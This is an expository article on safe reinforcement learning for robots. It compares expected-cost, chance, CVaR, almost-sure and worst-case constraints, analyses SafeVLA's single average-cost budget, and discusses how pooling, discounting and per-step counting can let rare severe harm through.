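# Expected-Cost, Chance, CVaR and Worst-Case Constraints for Rare Severe Harm by Robots

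## What does a robot's safety budget limit?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a system to do a task well while keeping harm within a stated limit. In robotics the limit is usually a budget. Engineers assign a numerical cost to each unwanted event, and training searches for behaviour whose average cost per attempt stays under a figure chosen beforehand. An average suits some harms, such as a household robot nudging a chair leg now and then. Other harms, such as injuring a person or breaking laboratory glassware, should almost never happen. For these, researchers have proposed limiting something other than the average, such as the probability of the harm, the cost of the worst few per cent of attempts, or the cost of every attempt.

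### Policies, episodes and costs

A robot's policy is the function, today usually a large neural network, that chooses its next action from what it has observed. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys vision-language-action (VLA) policies, the type that is becoming dominant in general-purpose robots. A VLA policy takes in camera images, an instruction such as "put the red block in the bowl" and often the positions of the robot's joints, and it outputs movement commands. Developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, then train it to imitate the actions in recordings of robots doing tasks, many of them under a human operator's control. This imitation training does not include a numerical measure of harm. Developers introduce a safety budget when they use reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, a scoring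 rule grades the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network towards behaviour that scores better.

Training of this kind proceeds by episodes. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or the time limit. Every step yields a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a cost of zero or more, which measures harm. The cost can be quite crude. In the simulated running tasks that Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use to compare training methods, a step costs 1 if the robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 if it does not. The episode cost $C$ is the sum over all $T$ steps:

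$$C = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{T-1}$$

An episode in those tasks lasts at most 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so a policy passes if it breaks the speed limit on an average of no more than 25 steps per episode.

Training algorithms often use a discounted version of this sum, in which a cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Discounting makes long-run predictions easier to learn, but it also shrinks a harm merely because it comes late. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an injury with a cost of 1,000 at step 300 adds only about 49 to the sum. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) drop the discount from one of their safety formulations because, they argue, a future threat matters as much as a present one in many engineering applications. Tetteh and Fleming keep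 it for training and remove it for evaluation. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) makes a similar distinction: it constrains the undiscounted total and uses the discount only in the critic, a network that predicts future cost from the current state and action. Readers comparing budgets across papers need to know which total each one limits, since 25 discounted units and 25 undiscounted units are different amounts of harm. $C$, as defined above, is undiscounted.

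### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for all this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget $d$. The problem is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

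$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

where $R$ is the total reward of an episode and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. The inequality is the expected-cost constraint, or average-cost budget. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the general form with several costs, each under its own bound, so that a single policy can face one budget for collisions and another for excessive force.

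The usual way to enforce the budget is to turn it into a price. The algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on cost. Suppose the budget is 2.3. If a batch of training episodes averages a cost of 5, the algorithm raises $\lambda$, and the next adjustment of the policy penalises cost more heavily. If the batch averages 2, the algorithm lowers $\lambda$, to zero if need be, and the policy gains more room to pursue reward. The two adjustments alternate until, with luck, the average settles at or under the budget.

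The method is appealing partly because averages can be added together. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) observe in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when reward and cost have the same discount, reward and weighted cost can be combined into a single score, and an algorithm built for plain reward can train on it. Tayal and Nambi (2026), who offer an alternative in *ShieldVLA*, say that most safety fine-tuning of VLA policies relies on such penalties. Tetteh and Fleming point out that with neural networks the multiplier is only an optimisation mechanism and doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will stay within the budget.

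### Five limits on one distribution

The same policy produces different episode costs on different attempts because the starting scene varies, the policy may choose actions partly at random, and the world responds in ways nobody fully controls. The episode cost therefore has a distribution, and a constraint limits one summary of it.

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the point with a policy under a budget of 25. Out of 100 episodes, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The average cost is 10, well within the budget, even though one episode in ten has four times the budgeted cost. The multiplier responds only to the gap between the average cost and the budget $d$, so it responds the same way to two policies with the same average, however different their worst episodes are.

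Other constraints replace the average with another summary.

| Constraint | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | The average cost over episodes must not exceed the budget. |
| Chance | $P(C > d) \le \delta$ | At most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes may cost more than $d$. |
| CVaR | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) \le d$ | The average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes must not exceed the budget. |
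| Almost-sure | $P(C \le d) = 1$ | Every episode must stay within the budget, except for a set of episodes with probability zero. |
| Worst-case | $\max_{u \in U} C_u \le d$ | The cost must stay within the budget for every outcome, disturbance or model $u$ in a stated set $U$, however improbable. |

A chance constraint can also limit the probability of a harm directly, as in $P(\text{injury}) \le \delta$, so nobody has to assign the injury a numerical cost. Chow and colleagues treat chance constraints as limits on the value at risk (VaR), the episode cost that only a stated fraction of episodes exceed. They find them most useful where failure is a well-defined state, such as a collision.

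Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst episodes. In a test of 100 episodes, $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is the mean cost of the ten worst, which is 100 in Tetteh and Fleming's example. The subscript $\alpha$ is the size of the tail here, so 0.1 means the worst 10% of episodes, but Chow and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the confidence level, so the same tail has $\alpha = 0.9$ in their notation.

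The almost-sure constraint does not average over outcomes. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, motivate it with planetary rovers. A single violation may lose the vehicle, so engineers do not want a constraint that holds only on average. The almost-sure and worst-case constraints coincide in simple settings, but they can cover different events. An almost-sure constraint covers every event with positive probability under the model of the environment, whereas a worst-case constraint covers whatever its author put in the set $U$, including events to which nobody can assign a probability.

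These five do not exhaust the literature, and the literature does not always divide it up this way. The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues lists seven formulations in two classes. The class that concerns average safety contains

- a budget on expected cumulative cost, which is the CMDP constraint;
- a budget on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, with later visits discounted;
- a "joint chance constraint", which caps the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode;
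- a cap on the expected cost of each separate step, with a threshold that may change from step to step.

The almost-sure class contains three constraints that must hold with probability 1: a budget on cumulative cost, a per-step cap with a fixed threshold, and a per-step cap with a threshold that changes. A chance constraint is filed under averages because a probability is the average of a variable that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not.

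The survey also proves that the cumulative forms can be rewritten as per-step forms. For the almost-sure budget, this means setting the threshold at each step to whatever budget remains. According to the survey, the almost-sure class usually achieves more safety and less reward. CVaR and worst-case constraints are not among the seven. The survey's introduction mentions worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria only as separate groups, taken from a 2015 survey by García and Fernández.

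### Two policies with the same average

Consider two policies for a household robot. Policy A bumps furniture twice in every episode, at a cost of 1 a bump. Policy B never bumps anything, but it injures a person in one episode in 500, at a cost of 1,000. Their average costs are

$$\mathbb{E}[C_A] = 2 \times 1 = 2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[C_B] = \tfrac{1}{500} \times 1{,}000 = 2$$

Policy A has a cost of exactly 2 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 499 episodes out of 500 and 1,000 in the remaining one. Despite these very different distributions, both policies have an expected cost of 2 and meet a budget of 2.3 with the same slack of 0.3. In training, the algorithm would therefore reduce the multiplier that penalizes cost by the same amount for each. *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on training against the tail of the cost distribution, argues for moving beyond expected cost because many safe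 runs can offset a rare catastrophe in the average.

The comparison depends on a judgement that one injury is as bad as 1,000 bumps, which many cost functions don't include. The speed-limit tasks above assign a cost of 1 to each violating step, and so does training in *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the main VLA example. If every violation has a cost of 1, policy A still averages 2, but policy B averages $1/500 = 0.002$. By that measure, policy B, which injures people, looks a thousand times safer than policy A, which bumps into chairs, and would pass even a very strict budget.

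### Rare, severe and irreversible

The phrase "rare severe harm" runs together three properties that can come apart.

Frequency is how often the harm occurs (for policy B, with probability $p = 1/500$ per episode). Severity is how bad a single occurrence is, which a cost function can record only in the size of the cost. Irreversibility means that nobody can undo the harm afterwards. A permanent scratch on a table hardly matters, while a robot blocking a fire exit is a serious hazard that ends when somebody moves the robot, provided there was no fire in the meantime.

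Suppose a laboratory robot breaks a flask in one episode in 500, exactly as often as policy B causes an injury. The two harms are equally rare but differ in severity and irreversibility. A flask is cheap and easily replaced, whereas the injured person may never fully recover. If the flask held the only sample from a year-long experiment, however, the loss is permanent even though nobody was hurt.

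Wachi and colleagues note in their survey that conventional reinforcement learning algorithms assume some policy can lead from any state to any other. This assumption fails where an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action. Under one definition of safety, which Gu and colleagues credit to Moldovan and Abbeel in their review, an agent is safe if it can return to each state it visits from any other state it visits, so that all its errors are reversible. Simulators hide the problem because a reset undoes any harm before the next episode begins. Li and colleagues stress that on a physical robot, no filter can correct an action once it has been taken.

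None of the five formulas has a term for irreversibility. A designer who wants to account for it has to assign a higher cost to irreversible harms, give them a separate constraint with a very small $\delta$, or include the situations that lead to them in the set $U$.

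## What did an average-cost budget achieve in a large robot policy?

The SafeVLA project put an expected-cost constraint on a VLA policy. Zhang and colleagues know of no earlier work that explicitly built safety constraints into such a policy. They started from SPOC, a VLA policy that had learned household tasks by imitating millions of frames of expert behaviour in simulation. Their main comparison is with FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same starting policy by reinforcement learning for task success alone, and so shows how further training affects safety when harm is not penalised.

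### Simulated houses and five kinds of violation

The team's benchmark, Safety-CHORES, has three tasks in computer-generated houses. In Safety-ObjNav the robot must find a named object and drive up to it. In Safety-PickUp it must pick up an object already in view, and Safety-Fetch combines the two. The robot has two cameras and chooses among 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm, turning by 6 or 30 degrees, or extending its arm. An episode lasts at most 600 steps. The policy is tested in houses it was not trained in, with 200 for navigation, 171 for picking up and 172 for fetching.

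The simulator checks for five kinds of violation:

- corner: the robot collides while in a confined space, which the simulator recognises by comparing the number of reachable and unreachable points nearby;
- blind spot: the robot hits something that it saw a moment ago but that is now out of view;
- fragile collection: the robot disturbs an item in a dense cluster of movable objects;
- critical point: the robot upsets a precariously placed object, such as a knife balanced on a table edge (the simulator finds these by giving every object a tiny push and noting which ones move);
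- dangerous equipment: the robot touches anything on a list of hazardous objects, which includes gas, a handsaw and a grenade.

None of the five involves a person. The rule for fragile collections is also broader than its name, because it tests whether objects are crowded together, not whether they can break. One example incident from Zhang and colleagues involved a radio, a webcam and some paper.

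### One budget for everything

Each violation costs 1, whatever its kind. The episode cost is therefore a count:

$$C = N_{\text{corner}} + N_{\text{blind}} + N_{\text{fragile}} + N_{\text{critical}} + N_{\text{equipment}}$$

A robot that stays stuck in a corner and collides at 50 steps in a row adds 50 to this total. If a violation takes several steps, as when the robot bumps a table and a knife then falls, the simulator records the cost at the last step.

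The paper's general formulation allows a separate limit for each kind of cost, but its training equations add the costs together and use one multiplier for the total. The instructions that Zhang and colleagues published with their code also use a single cost limit, set to 2.31964 for navigation. This is 20% of 11.5982, the average cost at which FLaRe's training had levelled off. The limit allows the robot about 2.3 violations per episode on average.

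Zhang and colleagues say it is common practice to set the limit as a percentage of a baseline, and they prefer this to an arbitrary absolute number. But the limit then depends on how often the baseline commits violations and doesn't account for how many a household could tolerate. FLaRe averages more than 43 violations per fetching episode, so the same 20% rule would allow about 8.7 per episode.

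### Fewer violations at no cost in success

The budget worked as intended. In navigation training the average cost usually fell below the limit within about the first million steps and stayed there, while the success rate went on rising slowly. Zhang and colleagues report these results in the test houses:

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Mean cost, FLaRe | Mean cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
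| Navigate to an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.356 | 1.854 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.076 | 0.372 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.364 | 8.084 |

The SafeVLA paper reports an 83.58% average reduction in cost, calculated from the mean costs summed across tasks, which were 62.8 for FLaRe and 10.3 for SafeVLA. Fetching accounts for two thirds of the difference. The average success rate rose from 78% to 81%, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 3.85%. In navigation, the gain was about nine extra successes in 200 houses, too few to show that the constraint made the robot more capable. It does suggest that the robot became safer with little or no loss of task success.

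Two further experiments help explain where the improvement came from. In one, Zhang and colleagues replaced the adjustable multiplier with fixed penalties on cost. No fixed penalty that met the same limit reached as high a success rate. In the other, they kept the multiplier but trained the policy in simple one-room scenes without the hazards. The resulting policy had a mean cost of 5.01 in the full test, more than twice the budget, and its success rate dropped to 64.5%. An average-cost budget limits the mean cost over the training scenes, so a policy that rarely meets a hazard in training can satisfy the budget without learning to avoid that hazard.

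### The worst episodes

An average-cost budget doesn't directly limit the worst episodes, but they still improved greatly. Among the test episodes whose costs Zhang and colleagues plot, no SafeVLA episode had a cost above 10, and SafeVLA's highest cost was 1/35 of FLaRe's. If SafeVLA's highest cost was close to 10, FLaRe's worst episode had around 350 violations.

This is less surprising given how averages work. At a mean cost of 1.854, 200 episodes have a total cost of about 371, and one episode with 350 violations would use up nearly all of it. When a few runaway episodes account for much of the average, the training algorithm has to remove them to meet a sufficiently tight budget.

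The plot probably covers navigation only. The published correlation statistics for the same analysis imply about 190 episodes per method, which is close to the 200 navigation houses and far below the 543 houses in all three tasks. Fetching is very unlikely to have had such a short tail, because its mean cost was 8.08. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours of the walls, floors and other surfaces, the mean for fetching rose to 15.3, so some of those episodes must have had costs above 10.

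FLaRe's failed episodes tended to have higher costs than its successful ones, with a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success. For SafeVLA the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.014). Zhang and colleagues treat this as no correlation because they set their significance threshold at 1%, but it would be significant at the more usual 5%. The safer reading is that SafeVLA's failures still tended to have somewhat higher costs than its successes, but much less so than FLaRe's.

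Zhang and colleagues then built scenes with unfamiliar goals and instructions in which every policy failed almost every time. FLaRe averaged 71.68 violations per episode, SPOC 14.63 and SafeVLA 2.20. The SafeVLA policy tended to explore cautiously for a limited time and then mostly stop moving, while FLaRe's robot kept going. In one demonstration described on their project page, an unconstrained robot gets stuck in a narrow hallway and repeatedly collides with the furniture and walls. FLaRe was trained from SPOC by reinforcement learning for task success alone, and it committed about five times as many violations as SPOC in these scenes.

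These substantial results suggest that an average-cost budget can reduce the tail, but the budget did not hold under all conditions. With altered lighting, colours or materials, SafeVLA's mean navigation cost ranged from 2.49 to 3.21, above the limit of 2.3 but about a quarter of FLaRe's cost in normal conditions. Rewording the instructions with synonyms raised FLaRe's mean cost to 41.5, but SafeVLA's only to 2.5.

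However, all these figures count violations, so an episode in which the robot's only violation is touching a handsaw once has a cost of 1, which is lower than average.

### Costs by kind of violation

Zhang and colleagues also break the mean cost down by type of violation. The last two columns below show how many violations those means imply if each policy had 200 test episodes. The published table gives only the means, but every FLaRe and SafeVLA entry is a multiple of 0.005, as it would be with 200 episodes, and the totals are close to the navigation results above.

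| Violation | SPOC, mean | FLaRe, mean | SafeVLA, mean | FLaRe, count in 200 | SafeVLA, count in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 | 1,558 | 107 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 | 746 | 218 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 | 44 | 11 |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 50 | 5 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 4 | 13 |
| All kinds | 13.279 | 12.010 | 1.770 | 2,402 | 354 |

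Corner and blind-spot violations make up 96% of FLaRe's total, so most of what SafeVLA removed was repeated bumping into things. Fragile-collection violations fell by nine tenths, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 per episode under FLaRe to 0.065 under SafeVLA. Zhang and colleagues say the table shows improvement in all five categories, which is true compared with SPOC but not with FLaRe.

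A single budget for summed violations lets a policy trade fewer violations of one kind for more of another. Compared with FLaRe, SafeVLA has 0.225 fewer fragile-collection violations per episode and 0.045 more equipment contacts. The constraint applies only to their sum, which is 0.18 lower. The multiplier gives brushing against a stack of paper the same weight as touching a handsaw, so a policy that avoids two of the first by committing one of the second counts as safer. A policy that never hit a wall or disturbed an ornament but touched dangerous equipment an average of 2.3 times per episode would also meet the budget.

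The single multiplier $\lambda$ also responds to the combined total of all five harms. SafeVLA's total of 1.77 is below the limit, and if the training average were that low, the algorithm would lower $\lambda$. This would weaken the penalty on equipment contacts as well as on bumps, even if equipment contacts had become more frequent. A separate budget for equipment contacts, or a heavier weight on each one, would prevent this.

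It is much less clear whether the SafeVLA policy made such an exchange, because it did not start with FLaRe's low contact rate. Both methods started from SPOC, which had a rate of 0.218, and both reduced it. FLaRe reduced it further, even though it was trained without a safety cost, perhaps because a robot that heads straight for its target passes fewer objects, or by luck.

The counts are also very small. If the 17 equipment contacts were independent and the two policies were equally prone to them, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. That would be weak evidence of a difference even if the contacts were independent, and they probably weren't. In another demonstration on Zhang and colleagues' project page, a robot collides with a pitchfork and then drags it along, which can register as a violation at several consecutive steps. SafeVLA's 13 contacts might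 have come from three or four episodes and FLaRe's 4 from a single one, and a difference that small would not be evidence that either policy is more prone to contacts.

The evidence for the fall in fragile-collection violations is stronger. If the underlying rate had not changed and violations were independent, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 5 would be below one in a billion. Even if violations came in runs of five, making the split ten incidents to one, the chance would be about 1%.

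Another test in the paper makes it less likely that SafeVLA became careless around equipment. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to identify further kinds of unsafe behaviour not used in training. One was improper contact with electrical appliances such as printers and microwaves, which fell from 0.351 per episode under FLaRe to 0.015 under SafeVLA. Appliances differ from handsaws, but a policy that had learned to accept more contact with equipment in exchange for fewer bumps would probably have touched both more often.

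An earlier version of the paper reports a similar pattern. It separated costs to the robot, mostly from collisions, from costs to surrounding objects. When Zhang and colleagues halved the limit from 20% to 10% of FLaRe's cost, the total cost fell from 1.854 to 1.162 and the cost to the robot fell from 1.698 to 0.964, but the cost to objects rose from 0.156 to 0.198. Over 200 episodes, the cost to objects rose from about 31 to about 40, which is again too small an increase to rule out chance, but the tighter limit on total cost produced no measurable benefit for the objects.

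So the per-category results do not show whether SafeVLA is more dangerous around equipment than FLaRe. The constraint would not have prevented SafeVLA from being more dangerous there.

### Why every violation costs 1

Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs to get a clear baseline that would carry over to other settings, and because they argue that severity depends heavily on context. In their example, breaking glassware in a laboratory has worse consequences than dropping a cup at home. Their framework accepts costs of any size, and they call severity weights crucial for real-world deployment but leave them to future work. They also plan to try CVaR in place of the expected cost.

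Severity does depend on context, and no single cost for "broken glass" would suit both a kitchen and a chemistry laboratory. But equal costs treat all violations as equally bad, which is wrong in both places. They do make the results easier to interpret, since a mean cost of 1.77 means an average of 1.77 violations. With severity weights, readers would need to know the weights to tell whether a lower score meant fewer accidents or milder ones.

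### The physical robot

Almost all the evidence comes from simulation. According to Tayal and Nambi, who reuse the benchmark and SafeVLA's network design for their own comparison, the simulated robot is a Stretch RE1, which has a mobile base and one arm. For a physical demonstration, Zhang and colleagues ran the picking-up task on a different robot with two arms and dexterous hands. A separate pretrained model estimated object positions and orientations from camera images, and the team adjusted the simulator's physics to match the real robot's movements.

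Zhang and colleagues report that the robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, and they published videos. They do not report how many attempts it made, how often it succeeded, how many violations occurred or how FLaRe would have done on the same hardware. The demonstration shows that the learned behaviour can run on a real machine, but it provides no estimate of the average cost there, let alone the frequency of rare, serious events. They name extensive validation on physical robots as a necessary next step.

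## When does an average-cost budget let severe harm through, and when is it enough?

An average-cost budget lets severe harm through when the harm is assigned too low a cost relative to the budget, or when it shares the budget with lesser harms. In principle, the budget is enough when the severe harm has its own budget and each accident adds exactly 1 to the cost. Both points follow from short calculations, but these don't show whether anyone should assign a cost to an injury.

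### What an average guarantees

Suppose a fraction $q$ of episodes cost at least $k$ each. Since no episode has a negative cost, those episodes alone contribute at least $qk$ to the average, so $q$ cannot be larger than the average divided by $k$. This is Markov's inequality:

$$P(C \ge k) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{k}$$

If an injury costs 1,000 and the budget is 2.3, the probability of an injury is at most 2.3/1,000, or 0.23% per episode. A policy that injures a person in one episode in 435 and does no other harm stays just within the budget. A fleet of robots using that policy for 10,000 tasks a day would injure about 23 people a day. With the same budget, the designer would have to raise the cost of an injury to 2.3 million to bring the limit down to one in a million.

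The guarantee against injuries also depends on how clumsy the robot is. A robot that bumps furniture twice per episode uses 2 of its 2.3 units, which leaves 0.3 for injuries and limits them to 0.03% of episodes. A robot that never bumps anything may injure people almost eight times as often. This unintended result follows from putting both harms in one sum. If an injury costs 1, as every violation does in SafeVLA's training, the inequality only requires the probability of injury to be at most 2.3, which is always true because a probability can't exceed 1.

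Markov's inequality uses only the mean, so it has to allow for the worst distribution with that mean. Engineers sometimes know more about the distribution. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) consider expected cost justifiable when the distribution of costs is known to have no long tail. A gripper pad that loses about the same amount of rubber in every episode fits that description, as do light bumps at a steady rate. Where risk matters, they argue, there is rarely much reason to use the average beyond mathematical convenience. As an example, they ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average.

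### Giving the injury its own budget

A defender of average budgets can answer much of this by no longer measuring injuries in bumps. Let injury have its own cost, which is 1 if the robot injures a person and 0 otherwise. The episode ends at the first injury, so the cost cannot accumulate, and there is no discount. If $p$ is the probability of an injury in one episode, the expected injury cost is

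$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{injury}}] = 1 \times p + 0 \times (1-p) = p$$

If an episode costs 1 when it injures somebody and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of injury. A budget of $10^{-6}$ then limits that probability to one in a million per episode, so the expected-cost constraint is the same as a chance constraint.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, prove this equality for error states, their term for dangerous states that end the episode. They define risk as the probability of ever entering one, and look for the policy with the highest task value whose risk stays below a chosen threshold. Their algorithm starts with the safest policy it can find, then increases the task's weight until the risk is about to exceed the threshold.

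The first test used a grid of 36 squares, 11 of which were error states, where each move had a 0.21 probability of not going as intended. A policy trained only for reward exceeded the 13% risk threshold when starting from two of the 25 ordinary squares. The algorithm found a policy that stayed within the threshold from all 25.

The larger test was a simulated chemical plant. The controller had to keep the flow out of a tank steady and the tank's level within its permitted range throughout the episode. With a 10% limit on the probability of failure, the learned controller's squared deviation from the target flow averaged 0.020, compared with 0.048 for an earlier analytical solution. However, the learned controller had the advantage of observing the tank level, while the analytical solution fixed every outflow in advance. A second learned controller that could not observe the level did worse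 than the analytical solution at the 10% limit (0.062) and slightly better at a 20% limit.

When Geibel and Wysotzki added limits on chemical concentrations, the lowest risk they could reach was 6.2%. A budget of $10^{-6}$ would have matched the desired limit exactly, but none of their policies would have met it. Their thresholds of 10% and 20% were also large enough to check with 1,000 test runs per policy, while checking a limit of one in a million takes far more runs.

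The equality also hides differences between starting states, because the usual CMDP budget averages over them. Suppose a robot works equally often in 1,000 homes. In 999 of them it never injures anyone, but in the last, which has a steep staircase, it injures someone in one episode in 1,000. The overall probability of injury is one in a million, so the robot meets the budget, but one household faces a thousand times the intended risk. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid this by requiring the risk to stay under the threshold from every starting state of interest.

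### Counting steps, discounting and pooling

Few robot-training systems satisfy all the conditions for the equality. If a system assigns a cost of 1 to every harmful step, as SafeVLA does, an accident in which a robot pins someone's hand for 50 steps has a total cost of 50. The expected cost is then the probability of injury, $p$, multiplied by the average number of harmful steps in an episode that has any. If that average is 50, a budget of $10^{-6}$ limits $p$ to $2 \times 10^{-8}$, which is fifty times stricter than intended.

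The survey by Wachi and colleagues proves in general that an undiscounted budget on harmful steps is always at least as strict as the same limit on harmful episodes. The proof uses Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events happening is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The budget can therefore be stricter than needed, which can reduce task performance or leave no policy that meets it. It can also rank policies wrongly. Over the same number of episodes, a policy that injures 40 people for one step each has a lower cost than a policy that pins one person for 50 steps.

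Engineers may still have a practical reason to sum a cost over steps. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot and a small drone under safety constraints. They found that an all-or-nothing cost for the whole episode tended to stall learning, possibly because it gives so little feedback, and they used a summed cost instead.

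Ending the episode at the first injury can favor controllers that fail early. In the tank task, every deviation from the target flow carries a penalty, so a controller that fails early avoids all the later penalties. The weight on the injury cost has to be large enough to outweigh the penalties avoided.

Discounting understates the risk of harm that happens late in a task. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a harm at step 500 has a weight of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066. If every injury happened at that step, a discounted budget of $10^{-6}$ would allow a true probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, roughly 150 times the intended limit. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that discounting risk amounts to assuming that the robot may leave the task at any step with probability $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this implies an average episode of about 100 steps, so harm much later than that has little effect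 on the result.

Discounting stops some algorithms from oscillating between policies, so it can be hard to give up. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore suggest keeping two estimates of risk, a discounted one for learning and an undiscounted one for checking whether the policy is within its limit. On their grid, this produced the same policy as before.

Mestres and colleagues, who also got better results with a discount, calculate how much discounting weakens the guarantee. They divide the permitted probability $\delta$ equally among the steps and discount both the harm and the allowance. In the worst case, all the harm comes at the last step, where the discount is greatest. For an episode of 500 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, their formula guarantees only that the probability of harm is below about $30\delta$. Dividing the allowance by 30 restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint stricter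 when the harm comes earlier.

The equality no longer holds when different harms are pooled into one cost, as in SafeVLA and in the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use. If an injury adds 1 to such a sum, the budget limits the combined cost of all the harms rather than injuries alone.

### Severity weights, separate budgets and tighter budgets

Suppose a designer will tolerate an average of 2.3 bumps per episode but wants injuries in at most one episode in a million. Three obvious changes to the budget would each meet the injury limit in theory, if each injury counts once.

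| Remedy | Setting | What happens to bumps |
|---|---|---|
| Severity weight | A bump costs 1, an injury costs 2.3 million, and the total budget is 2.3. | They share a budget with injuries. |
| Separate budgets | Bumps have a budget of 2.3. Injuries cost 1 each and have a budget of $10^{-6}$. | Their limit stays the same. |
| Tighter budget | Every violation costs 1 and the total budget is $10^{-6}$. | The robot may bump something about once in a million episodes. |

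The tighter budget is the easiest to set up, but it restricts bumping a chair as strictly as injuring a person, and the simplest way for a policy to satisfy it is to keep the robot still. More modest tightening can help. Tetteh and Fleming found that lower budgets during training brought the worst episodes under control in two simulated running tasks, though stricter constraints failed in navigation tasks with many hazards.

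Severity weights let a designer distinguish between harms that share a budget, but limiting injuries this way may require the largest weight to be millions of times the smallest. Tayal and Nambi use a much narrower range of hand-set weights in part of ShieldVLA, where a vision-language model rates camera images for signs of danger. Contact with an obstacle and closeness to one each have a weight of 5, while a partly hidden obstacle has a weight of 2. These weights can be close together because they describe how dangerous a scene looks rather than how bad an outcome would be.

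Ratios of that size make training unstable. Suppose the true probability of injury is one in a million, an injury costs 2.3 million, and each training update uses 1,000 episodes. About 999 updates in 1,000 contain no injury, so the average injury cost is zero and the multiplier drifts down. In the other one, a single injury raises the average to 2,300, a thousand times the budget, so the multiplier jumps by about a thousand times its usual step.

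The critic has a similar problem because it usually learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions. An unexpected injury therefore produces an update about 2.3 million times as large as an unexpected bump does, which can overwrite much of what the critic had learned about bumps. Engineers often cap the size of updates to prevent this, but the cap also removes most of the extra weight that the injury was supposed to have.

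Mestres and colleagues had trouble with much more ordinary penalties. For comparison with their own method, they trained a drone policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and subtracted penalties from the reward when the drone came too close to obstacles or hit them. Larger penalties made the training unstable. They did not isolate the cause, and they accept that more careful tuning might have helped. In a squatting task for the humanoid, a penalty worked about as well as their constrained method once they found the right weight, but that weight varied greatly between tasks and they could not know it in advance.

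With a fixed penalty, the designer also doesn't know how large the risk is. Geibel and Wysotzki object that when error states are given a large negative reward, as is common, the policy will generally avoid them, but nobody knows how often it still enters them. They show that, with equal discounts, their own weighted objective has the same best policies as a suitably chosen penalty. For example, giving the task a weight of 0.5 relative to risk is equivalent to a penalty of 2 for entering an error state. Unlike a fixed penalty, their method estimates the risk separately and adjusts the weight until the estimate reaches the threshold.

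Separate budgets are the best of the three remedies for a harm as serious as injury, because a robot can't offset injuries to people by bumping into furniture less often. Injuries remain just as rare in the training data, though. If injuries are the only harm in the sum, a cost of 2.3 million with a budget of 2.3 is the same constraint as a cost of 1 with a budget of $10^{-6}$, in different units. Separate budgets do allow injuries to have their own critic and multiplier, so a rare injury no longer disrupts what the policy has learned about bumps.

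The designer also has to decide how finely to divide the harms. If bruises and deaths both count as injuries with a cost of 1, a robot can still cause more deaths and stay within the injury budget by causing fewer bruises. Separate budgets prevent this trade, but the permitted risks add up. Five severe harms, each limited to one in a million episodes, could together affect five episodes in a million.

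### Should an injury have a price?

Some defenders of the average would reject much of this effort as unnecessary. They rely on expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, which holds that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some measure of value. On this view, if an average leads to a bad result, someone assigned the wrong costs. If an injury cost one million instead of 1,000, policy B, which injures someone in one episode in 500, would have an average cost of 2,000, far above the budget of 2.3.

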